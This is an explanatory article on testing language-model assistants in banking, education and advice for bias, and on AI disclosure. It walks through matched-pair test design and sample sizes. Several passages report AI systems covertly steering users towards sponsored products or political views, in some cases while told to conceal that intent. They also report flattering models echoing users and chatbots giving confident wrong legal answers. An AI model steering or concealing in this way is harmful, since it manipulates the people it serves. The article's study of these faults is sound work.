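# Language models in customer service, education and advice: testing for bias and telling people about the AI

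## How these assistants are built, and what bias and transparency mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing and then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Companies, schools, banks and public bodies now use these models to answer customers, tutor and grade students, and advise people about money, health and the law. The assistant that people deal with is a whole system, which includes the model, the organisation's instructions to it, the documents and tools connected to it, and the chat window or phone line people use to reach it.

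Regulators, buyers and researchers worry that assistants may be biased, a word they use for several different faults. They also worry about transparency, because people may not know that they are talking to a machine, that a machine influenced a decision about them, or why it produced its output.

Estimates of how common assistants are depend on what a survey counts. In customer service, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 74% of the financial firms surveyed were at least piloting AI-powered customer support. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, asked a narrower question and found that 16% of the 105 firms that completed their full survey used AI agents (systems that can carry out steps of a task by themselves) for automated communication with customers, according to DIGIT's news report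 *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The gap is probably due in part to the first survey's inclusion of pilots, and many support chatbots would not count as agents. Far more of the firms in the British survey, 80%, used agents to support decisions by staff. In education, the research institute RAND found that 62% of US middle school, high school and college students used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% that May, as eSchool News (2026) reported. Those figures include students using AI tools that their schools did not supply.

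### One question, followed through the system

Suppose a bank customer types, "You charged me a £35 late fee in March, but I had already cancelled the card. Can I have it back?" Before the model receives this message, software assembles a much longer text around it.

The system prompt comes first. It contains standing instructions that the bank writes and the customer normally does not see. It might set a polite tone, forbid discussion of rival banks, and list the conditions for a refund. Even small items in it can matter a good deal. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested how language models decide consumer complaints, using a prompt that stated how firms had handled past ones. Firms had taken no action on about 66% of complaints, offered a non-monetary remedy on 31% and paid money on 3%. These proportions do not show what complainants deserved, and Priest treats all the results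 as conditional on a prompt that includes them. A complainant would have no way of knowing that the prompt contained these figures.

In the next step, called retrieval, the software searches the bank's own documents for passages that match the question, perhaps two paragraphs of the fee policy, and gives them to the model to use in its answer. If the search finds last year's policy, the answer will be fluent but out of date. The software may also add stored facts about the customer, such as a name, an account type, or notes from earlier chats. These facts can reveal the customer's likely sex, age or origin even when the question does not.

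The model then calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the service usually picks among the likely ones with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. If the assistant has tools, the model can also produce a structured request, for example to credit £35 to the account. Ordinary software checks the request against the bank's limits, then either pays the money or sends the case to an employee.

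A log should record the full text that went into the model, the passages that retrieval supplied, the answer, any action by a tool, and the version of the model. Without it, nobody can later work out why one customer got the £35 and another did not. Finally, the customer may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though customers who gave up halfway often leave no rating. The bank may use those ratings to rewrite the system prompt, and the vendor or the model's developer may use them in further training, so past customers' ratings can affect the answers that future customers get.

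Bias can enter at almost any of these points. In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) reviewed 70 empirical studies of language models in education and noted that bias arises from the model itself and also from how inputs are designed, how users interact with the system and how people interpret its outputs.

### Who controls which part

Three organisations are typically involved in providing the bank's assistant: the developer of the model, a software vendor that has built a product around it, and the bank. How they divide the work can vary.

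| Part | Who usually controls it | What the bank can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer | Its outputs, but rarely its training data |
| Retrieval software and interface | Software vendor | Settings, and whatever else the contract opens up |
| System prompt | Bank, sometimes on top of the vendor's own text | Its own text in full, the vendor's text only by agreement |
| Documents and customer records | Bank | Everything |
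| Tools and their limits | Bank, through the vendor's software | Everything the bank has configured |
| Logs and ratings | Vendor or bank | Depends on the contract |

Most organisations use AI made by others rather than building their own. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that free software and purchased external software were the most common ways for industries to adopt AI. According to DIGIT, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that British financial firms reported to the regulators and 53% of those the firms rated highly material. Among respondents, 34% cited limited transparency of external systems as a constraint.

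A buyer cannot normally read the text on which the developer trained the model, or learn which answers the developer's raters rewarded. It may not know what filters or extra instructions the developer applies, and the developer may change the model without changing the product's name. An organisation that runs an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters anyone can download, at least avoids unannounced changes. But it seldom gets the training data, and having the parameters does not explain why the model gave a particular answer. As Delikoura and colleagues point out, it is hard to trace how a particular input to these models leads to a particular output. In practice, a buyer learns about a model's faults by testing its outputs, preferably with the buyer's own prompt and documents in place.

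EU law divides responsibility for an AI system between providers and deployers. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The duty to build in a notice about the AI falls on providers. A bank that commissions an assistant from a vendor and launches it under its own brand can therefore be a provider, even though it wrote none of the code.

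### Four faults that people call bias

A group disparity is a systematic difference in treatment or outcomes between groups of people whose cases are otherwise alike. For example, the bank's assistant might refund the £35 more often to customers who write like graduates than to those who write like school leavers, on the same facts. The difference can also be in tone. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent two models 30 requests for career advice, each in eight versions that differed only in the user's stated age, sex and nationality. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", when the user was described as a younger man.

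Individual instability means the same case gets a different outcome after an irrelevant change, such as rewording, or after no change at all. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Bellibatlu and colleagues re-ran unchanged prompts through a clinical AI agent. The agent's action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs.

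Slant is a consistent lean towards one view, product or course of action that the answer doesn't disclose. An organisation can produce it with a line in the system prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of the 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when gently prompted to. Slant is hard for users to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people choose a free book. A sponsored title was picked by 61.2% of those who used a conversational assistant and 22.4% of those who used a search engine, and the vast majority detected no steering.

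In some languages or dialects, an assistant may also give answers that are less accurate, less complete or harder to use. A council's assistant might explain a housing benefit fully in English but give a thin, outdated account in Bengali because the council translated only some of its pages. Much research on dialect instead measures how models judge speakers. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), researchers had models rate the writers of paired tweets on twelve traits. The tweets in each pair had the same intent, but one was in standard American English and the other in African American Vernacular English. Bias against the vernacular grew significantly when the models rated both tweets together. A model could rate a speaker harshly and still explain a refund policy to them correctly, so an organisation that wants to know how good its assistant's answers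 are has to measure them directly.

### Passing on one fault and failing on another

Priest's study gives the clearest numbers showing that a system can treat groups almost equally on average and still decide the same complaint differently depending on how it is written. Language models rewrote 1,000 real complaints to a US consumer finance regulator, each in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, under instructions to keep every fact. Three systems (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, and Jev, a model that returns probabilities rather than text) then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no gap between groups in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point, which many organisations would consider a pass. Yet two versions of the same complaint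 got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. With GPT-5-mini, the decision varied among the 36 versions for 22.9% of complaints.

Suppose 100 complaints are each written in a formal and an informal style. Five get money only in the formal version, and another five only in the informal one. The two styles have the same payment rate, so the group gap is zero, even though the outcome depended on wording for ten of the 100 complainants. Counting changed decisions would reveal all ten, because changes in opposite directions don't cancel out.

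The rewriting models sometimes altered the facts. Two other models, acting as auditors, flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of a sample of the rewrites. Removing the flagged versions made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's disagreement over money on the audited complaints fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. As a remedy, Priest also converted every complaint into one plain, neutral style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social class gap by 87%, but with no detectable gain in stability. It also reversed the direction of two of Jev's gaps, so a fix for one model can create a new disparity in another.

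Even when bias means group disparity, the result depends on what the tester measures. Neither model in the study by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues refused to help anyone, so a tester who checked only refusals would have found no disparity and missed the hedging. The models were old by 2026 and the researchers took only one answer per version, so the pattern may not hold for a current product.

A test that compares customers is even more likely to miss slant. If an assistant steers every customer to the bank's most expensive card, however they phrase the question, it treats all groups alike and its answers are completely stable.

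### Three things a person might be told

An AI notice is a statement that a person is dealing with an AI system. The European Commission says it is meant to help people make informed decisions about the interaction and adjust their trust in the content. The notice does not indicate whether the answers are accurate or fair. The EU duty to give one covers only direct interaction, in which the system itself communicates with the person. The duty does not apply if an employee reads the assistant's output and passes it on, because the customer is then dealing with a human.

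A person may still want to know that an AI influenced a human's decision or advice. An employee who handles the complaint about the £35 might ask an assistant for a recommendation, accept it, and sign the letter. The British figures of 80% of firms for decision support and 16% for automated customer communications suggest that this may be more common than a customer talking to an agent, at least in finance, although not all of that support concerns customers. An employee can easily pass on the assistant's faults. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps staff draft messages to patients and uses different language for different demographic groups. Each patient sees one message from a member of staff and has nothing to compare it with. Laws on consequential decisions, which are separate from the rules on AI notices,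 govern when an organisation must disclose this kind of influence.

It is harder to explain how the AI reached its output. If the bank keeps good logs, it can report which policy the assistant retrieved, which customer records it used and which refund limit applied. It can also ask the model to write an explanation, but that explanation is more generated text and may not match the calculation behind the decision. Such explanations can also differ between demographic groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the justifications that five models gave for decisions in hiring, medical triage, credit and law. Differences between demographic groups in explanation length were 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B, and two attempts to correct the models through their prompts had no significant effect on differences in style. A bank that lets the model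 explain its refusals would have to test both the refusals and the explanations for bias.

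## Finding where people take the answer as authoritative

An organisation can't test every answer its assistant might give, so it has to decide which kinds to test first. It is best to start with answers that people will probably act on without checking and that would leave them worse off if wrong. Pension advice nearly always meets both criteria, opening hours rarely do, and a short scoring exercise helps to sort the answers in between.

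### Listing and ranking the answers

The exercise starts with a list of answer types. If the assistant is already running, staff can read a few hundred logged conversations and group the answers by what a user might do next, rather than by topic. "When does the branch open?" and "Will the branch refund my fee?" are both about a branch, but a user might plan a visit around the first answer and make a decision about money based on the second. Before launch, staff can use old emails and call records instead. A sample will miss rare questions, so staff should also check the assistant's documents and tools to see what else it could answer. The list should include answers the assistant is not supposed to give, because customers will still ask a card-services assistant about their pensions.

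Each answer type then gets a score from 0 to 2 on four questions:

- Does the answer state a rule, judge the person or recommend an action? A plain fact scores 0, a rule 1, and a judgement or recommendation 2.
- Can the user check it before acting? It scores 0 if a minute with another source is enough, 1 if checking takes effort or knowledge, and 2 if the user has no practical way to do it.
- Who bears the loss if it is wrong? The score is 0 if the organisation does, 1 if the loss is small or shared, and 2 if a serious loss falls on the user.
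- Can the result be undone? It scores 0 if this is easy, 1 if it takes effort or is possible only for a time, and 2 if it is usually impossible.

| Answer | What it does | Can the user check it? | Who bears the loss? | Can it be undone? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | States a fact (0) | Yes, by phone or on the door (0) | The user, who wastes a trip (1) | Yes, by going back another day (0) | 1 |
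| Refund eligibility | States a rule (1) | Partly, if the policy is public and clear (1) | The customer, or the organisation if a complaint succeeds (1) | Partly: a refund can come late, but the customer may have spent money in the meantime (1) | 4 |
| Essay grade | Judges the student's work (2) | Hardly: the student sees one grade for one essay (2) | The student (2) | Yes, by re-marking, until the grade counts towards a final result (1) | 7 |
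| Pension recommendation | Recommends an action (2) | No: the outcome may take decades to appear (2) | The customer (2) | Often not (2) | 8 |

The scores are rough, and sensible people will disagree about some of them. Nobody has validated the weights, so the ranking matters more than the totals. A low total can also hide one serious problem, so any answer that could cause the user a serious and permanent loss belongs in the first round of testing.

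Scores also depend on the setting. A pharmacy's opening hours matter much more to someone who needs medicine tonight. An essay grade scores lower if a teacher reads every essay and forms their own view before confirming the mark.

Whether an answer states a rule, makes a judgement or gives a recommendation also suggests which fault to look for. A stated rule may be out of date, or may change when a customer rewords the question. Judgements need testing for disparity between groups and instability for the same individual, and recommendations need testing for slant.

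### Two wrong answers with an institution's name on them

The refund row resembles a well-known case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced rate within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with that policy.

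In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He added that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

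Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model, but the tribunal's reasoning applies either way. Other courts need not follow a small-claims decision. The case is still useful for ranking answers, because Rivers found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot even though its answer linked to the correct policy. Moffatt also bore the loss for 15 months before the tribunal shifted it to the airline, and many people with a few hundred dollars at stake would have given up.

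New York City's MyCity chatbot gave wrong answers about the law on an official government site. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners, and promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages in a press release. In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, published the results of their tests. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the bot answered that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of these are illegal, with rare exceptions for refusing vouchers.

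Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that the city left the bot online but changed the text around it. The page had already warned of occasional "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new text called the bot a beta product, asked users to double-check its answers through the links, and told them not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. A city spokesperson defended the bot to Engadget by pointing to such disclaimers, according to *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024). But when The Markup asked the bot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes, contradicting the page.

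The bot stayed up for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The reports document the bot's answers, but not how many owners acted on them.

### Why people believe the wording

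People judge an answer partly by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of a model's explanations and how certain they sounded, and both affected people's confidence in the answers. But models can sound certain when they are wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested models on the same exam questions in several languages. GPT-4o, the most accurate of them, got about 15% of its strongly worded answers wrong. The Llama 3.1 models were about as accurate when they hedged as when they sounded sure. These are old models and current ones will have different error rates, but users still can't tell from the tone alone which confident answers are wrong.

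*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that adding references also raised people's trust, whether or not the links were valid. The experiment involved 4,927 US adults and used real answers from Google's AI search summaries. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), even random citations increased trust. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, although some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

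Some evidence is more favourable to references. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on whether people catch an AI adviser's errors. They found that source citations were associated with less reliance on incorrect answers, while explanations without sources could increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. References probably protect people from errors only if they open them, and reassure people who don't.

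A chatbot's tone can also affect whether people accept its answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it gave them incorrect information. Across four studies in *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and accepted it more readily, when it came from an AI rather than a human. If the same holds for refused refunds and low grades, people may complain less about an assistant's bad decisions than about an employee's, and a small number of complaints would be weak evidence that the assistant's decisions are sound.

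People can also mistake agreement for neutrality. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes experiments in which participants called flattering models "objective" or "fair" even when the models only echoed the participants' views.

### Whether people notice a slant

Researchers have tested slant by secretly instructing a model to favour one side and measuring whether its users move towards it. In an early example, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, and the rest saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, which hidden prompts steered towards one side.

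People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue in their posts for the side its suggestions supported. Their answers to a later survey also shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. Researchers usually call a shift of that size small. In the survey, 45% of those who wrote with the model that favoured social media thought that social media was good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone. Only 10% of people noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the model supported their own view, and 30% noticed when it opposed their view.

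Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and fracking. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reported that attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, the shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so new information can't explain all of the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

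*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen. Writers who receive suggestions start by evaluating them, which shapes what they write next. They still feel in full control because they could always edit the result.

A slanted chatbot can also affect people's decisions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 US Democrats and Republicans act as a mayor dividing money among four public services. Participants made a first plan, discussed it with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, and then made a final plan. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

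In this experiment, 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised the bias, far more than in the writing studies. Recognising it made no detectable difference to how much their views shifted. Noticing bias could still give some protection, because the sample was small and people who notice it may differ from others in ways that also affect how easily they change their minds.

Commercial steering was harder to spot. In the book-choosing experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3% of the people whom the assistant actively steered reported any bias. When the researchers also told the model to conceal its intent, this fell to 14.6%. Concealment made the steering less effective, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance.

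### When people discount or check the answer

All of these experiments gave participants the subject on which the AI was slanted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the subject has to come up on its own. They recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot used by one group argued against each member's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

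The covert arguments moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end of the study, moved them by 0.36. One reason for the gap is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw it mentioned. Even among people the arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it.

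These results are reassuring about general chatbots, but less so about an organisation's assistant. Velez and colleagues also paid participants to discuss social media with the same chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A pension assistant is closer to this experiment, because its users come to talk about pensions and any slant on that subject can affect nearly every conversation. It is uncertain how far findings about opinions apply to people's own financial decisions.

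People learn to discount a bad adviser if they find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants difficult reasoning questions and let them discuss five with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed the unhelpful model 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, with no reliable difference between the two.

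The four answers in the table differ in how easily people can discover an error. A customer who gets the wrong opening hours soon finds the door locked. One who gets a wrong answer about refunds finds out when an employee rejects the claim, possibly after the customer has spent the money. A student may never learn what a fair grade would have been, and a pension customer may wait 20 years for feedback that is hard to interpret even then.

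Having money at stake also makes people more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with a financial incentive asked for AI advice less often, and those with access to it answered more accurately than without the incentive. But they were still much less willing to admit they did not know than people without access to AI. A pension customer has a lot at stake, but may not know enough to check the answer, even when being careful.

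People can also be wary of AI in general. Li and Aral presented identical text as either AI output or ordinary search results, and people trusted it less when they believed AI had produced it. This may not hold for an assistant on a bank's or a council's own site, where the institution's name appears beside the answer. Blanchard and colleagues found that direct studies of such assistants are still rare.

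They also distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often treat as the same thing. A person may doubt an answer and still follow it, or try to check it and fail to find the error. In *The Decision to Verify*, some participants with high trust in chatbots checked an answer by asking the same chatbot again. General warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects in the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence is limited.

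An organisation can find out which pattern holds for its own users by recording what they do after an answer, such as whether they open the source, change their plans or contact staff. Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute, because Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people preferred an AI search tool even when it led them to less accurate decisions. If only a few customers in a hundred open the policy link under a refund answer, that answer's score for checking should rise from 1 to 2.

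## Designing a bias test and reading the result

After ranking its assistant's answers, an organisation can check the highest-ranked ones with a matched-pair test. The tester sends the assistant two versions of a case that differ only in a cue about the person, such as a name, and compares the answers. Social scientists have tested employers this way for decades by sending them fictitious job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Assistants are easier to test because the tester can send them the same case thousands of times at little cost.

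The complaint about the £35 late fee is a useful example because Priest tested almost the same decision and documents each step of the method.

### Choosing the outcome, the groups and the cue

The test should measure something the customer receives, in this case the refund, because the scores behind a decision can be misleading. Jev's probabilities varied less between versions of a complaint than its choice of remedy did. But when Priest converted those probabilities into decisions that paid out as often as GPT-4o-mini's, two versions of a complaint still got different decisions about money 3.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for GPT-4o-mini. If the assistant only gives advice, the tester needs a yes-or-no question about each answer, such as whether it told the customer to ask for a refund. Whoever judges the answers should not know which version of the complaint each one came from.

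The tester then picks the groups to compare, usually those that the law protects and those that make up much of the customer base. Comparing more groups raises the chance of a false positive. If a test makes 20 comparisons and no real differences exist, about one will still look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Statistical corrections can reduce this risk, but they make real gaps harder to detect.

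A tester can signal a user's group through a name, a stated identity, an earlier conversation or a way of writing, and the choice can change the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 on 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled race in all four ways, using African American Vernacular English as the way of writing. The right advice never depended on race. Yet in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, the model clearly favoured Black users under at least one cue and White users under at least one other. A tester using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which group the model favoured 32.4% of the time.

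One reason is that some cues are much stronger than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99.3% of Black users from a stated identity, 9.7% from dialect and under 2% from earlier conversations. But a cue can also change the answer when the model doesn't infer the user's race from it. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. Dialect changes vocabulary and sentence structure, which may affect the output directly.

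No single cue is always the most sensitive test for bias. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models refused more requests when the prompt described the user as Black, and refused almost none when the request was in dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found that a label had more effect than dialect, but in that study the label increased stereotyping. The bank should therefore test the cues its assistant receives in use, which are probably the name on the customer's record and the customer's own writing, and report a result for each.

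### Writing the variants and checking the facts

Software can swap names automatically, as long as the rest of the text determines the right answer. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, had GPT-5.1 write sentences that met this condition, then inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies. The results closely matched those from real text. For Llama 3 70B, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Invented cases may therefore be good enough for tests with names. But customers' messages are messier than news-style sentences, so a bank with old complaints on file should start from those.

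Changing the writing style is harder. Priest had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrite every complaint in all 36 styles, giving two independent versions of each style. For Jev, among versions of the same complaint, effects of social style that appeared in both sets explained only about 1.6% of the variation in the probability of a payment. The choice of rewriting model explained 47%, and accidents of wording in individual rewrites probably explained most of another 39%. With only one rewrite per style, a tester can't distinguish such an accident from an effect of the style on that complaint.

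Somebody also has to check that the rewrites kept the facts the same. Priest used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 as auditors. When tested on texts with deliberately altered facts, they caught 99% and 98% respectively. They were much less consistent on ordinary rewrites, where one flagged more than three times as many material changes as the other, and both flagged the same rewrite only 1.8% of the time. It would be sensible for people to read a sample as well, starting with the pairs that got different decisions.

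Each group must also get the same mix of cases. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that they had failed to do this in their own test of hiring decisions. Their software had put Black names on weaker applications, so when they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was 0.01 points.

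### Adding repeats and positive controls

A model can give different answers to the same text. When Priest sent GPT-4o-mini identical complaints a second time, its choice among the three remedies changed in 2.8% of cases. Without repeats, a tester would blame the cue for changes that happen anyway. The repeats should use the settings that customers get, and the tester should mix the groups in random order so that a model update halfway through doesn't affect one group more than another.

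A positive control is a change that should alter the answer. An assistant that rejects every refund request treats all groups alike, and only a positive control would show that it ignores what customers write. For each of 200 complaints, Priest made a stronger version that added a documented bank error and a loss in dollars, and a weaker version in which the problem was the customer's own fault. GPT-4o-mini's payment rate was 91.5 percentage points higher for the stronger versions than for the weaker ones.

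Testers can check their statistical analysis in a similar way, by adding a known bias to the results and seeing whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran added gaps of several sizes to their rankings of medical cases. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero, and the gaps that researchers were arguing about were that small.

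### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the main run, the tester should write down the outcome, the comparisons, the number of cases, the reasons for excluding any, and the largest acceptable gap. Otherwise it is too easy to search the results for a comparison that looks good or alarming. Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then recorded the hypotheses and analysis code and ran the analysis once on 1,000 new complaints. Nine of the 12 predictions about which styles would do better held up. Priest chose some benchmarks only after seeing the results, including a limit of one percentage point on group gaps, and so uses them to describe the size of the results, not as tests.

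### What the worked study found

A test report should give group disparity and individual instability separately. All three of Priest's systems had small group gaps, but they differed in how steady their decisions on individual complaints were.

| System | Two versions of a complaint get different decisions about money | Complaints with any such difference across 36 styles | Response to facts, as a multiple of the largest style gap |
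|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% | 387 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% | 75 |

GPT-5-mini looks best in the last column and worst in the other two. The multiple compares the effect of the facts with the average gap between groups, which was tiny for GPT-5-mini because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A high multiple shows that the model responds to the facts, but it doesn't show whether the same customer would get the same decision after rewording.

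GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and GPT-5-mini from August 2025, so both were more than a year old when Priest tested them in October 2026. Jev is a 2026 product. The figures may differ for newer models, but the method will work on any of them.

Priest's attempt to correct the gaps shows why a fix needs its own test. Rewriting complaints in one plain style nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's education and social class gaps on a scale from no action, through a non-monetary remedy, to money. But the social class gap in payments alone only roughly halved, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points. The 500 complaints in this trial had larger gaps than the full thousand, and a repeat on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the improvement. Jev's age and education gaps reversed and were nearly as large as before, so younger and less educated styles now did slightly better.

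The conversion had other drawbacks. At least one auditor flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of the converted texts. The converted texts were also less emotional, and a customer's distress can be a sign of vulnerability that a bank ought to notice. Priest recommends giving the plain version only to the model and keeping the original for the record and for staff. Deciding each complaint in three standard styles and taking the majority result tripled the running cost, and for GPT-4o-mini it reduced disagreement over money only from 4.1% to 3.6%.

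### How many pairs to run

Only the pairs that get different decisions are evidence of a gap between groups. Suppose a tester submits each of 1,000 complaints under two names, and 50 pairs get different decisions. If 35 of those favour the first name and 15 the second, the gap is 20 in 1,000, or two percentage points. McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether such a split could easily arise by chance. A split of 28 to 22 could, but 35 to 15 could not. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the common "exact conditional" version of the test needs considerably more pairs to detect the same gap than the "mid-p" or standard large-sample version.

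The number of pairs needed depends on two quantities. Let q be the share of pairs that disagree and d the gap the tester wants to detect, both as fractions. Then

n ≈ (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d if it exists. The statistics company Zarathu publishes the formula with code and credits it to a 1987 paper by R. J. Connor. A small pilot can supply q.

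| Share of pairs that disagree | To detect a 2-point gap | To detect a 1-point gap | To detect a half-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 pairs | 3,900 | 15,700 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 7,800 | 31,400 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 15,700 | 62,700 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs, and an unstable assistant needs a larger test because its random changes hide the pattern. Pairing still makes the test much smaller, because the two halves of a pair are similar. With unrelated complaints, a tester would need about 9,800 in each group to detect a difference between refund rates of 48% and 50%. In an example from *power pairedproportions*, part of the manual for the statistical software Stata, the chance of detecting a difference with 100 pairs rises from 35% to 87% as the correlation within pairs rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

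The formula assumes that each pair comes from a different case. A tester who sends each of 20 complaints under 50 pairs of names has 1,000 pairs but only 20 complaints, and one odd complaint could affect 50 results. Extra versions of each complaint help average out chance effects of wording, which is partly how Priest could detect gaps of about half a point with 1,000 complaints, but they can't make up for a narrow choice of cases.

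### Why the four-fifths rule misleads for rare outcomes

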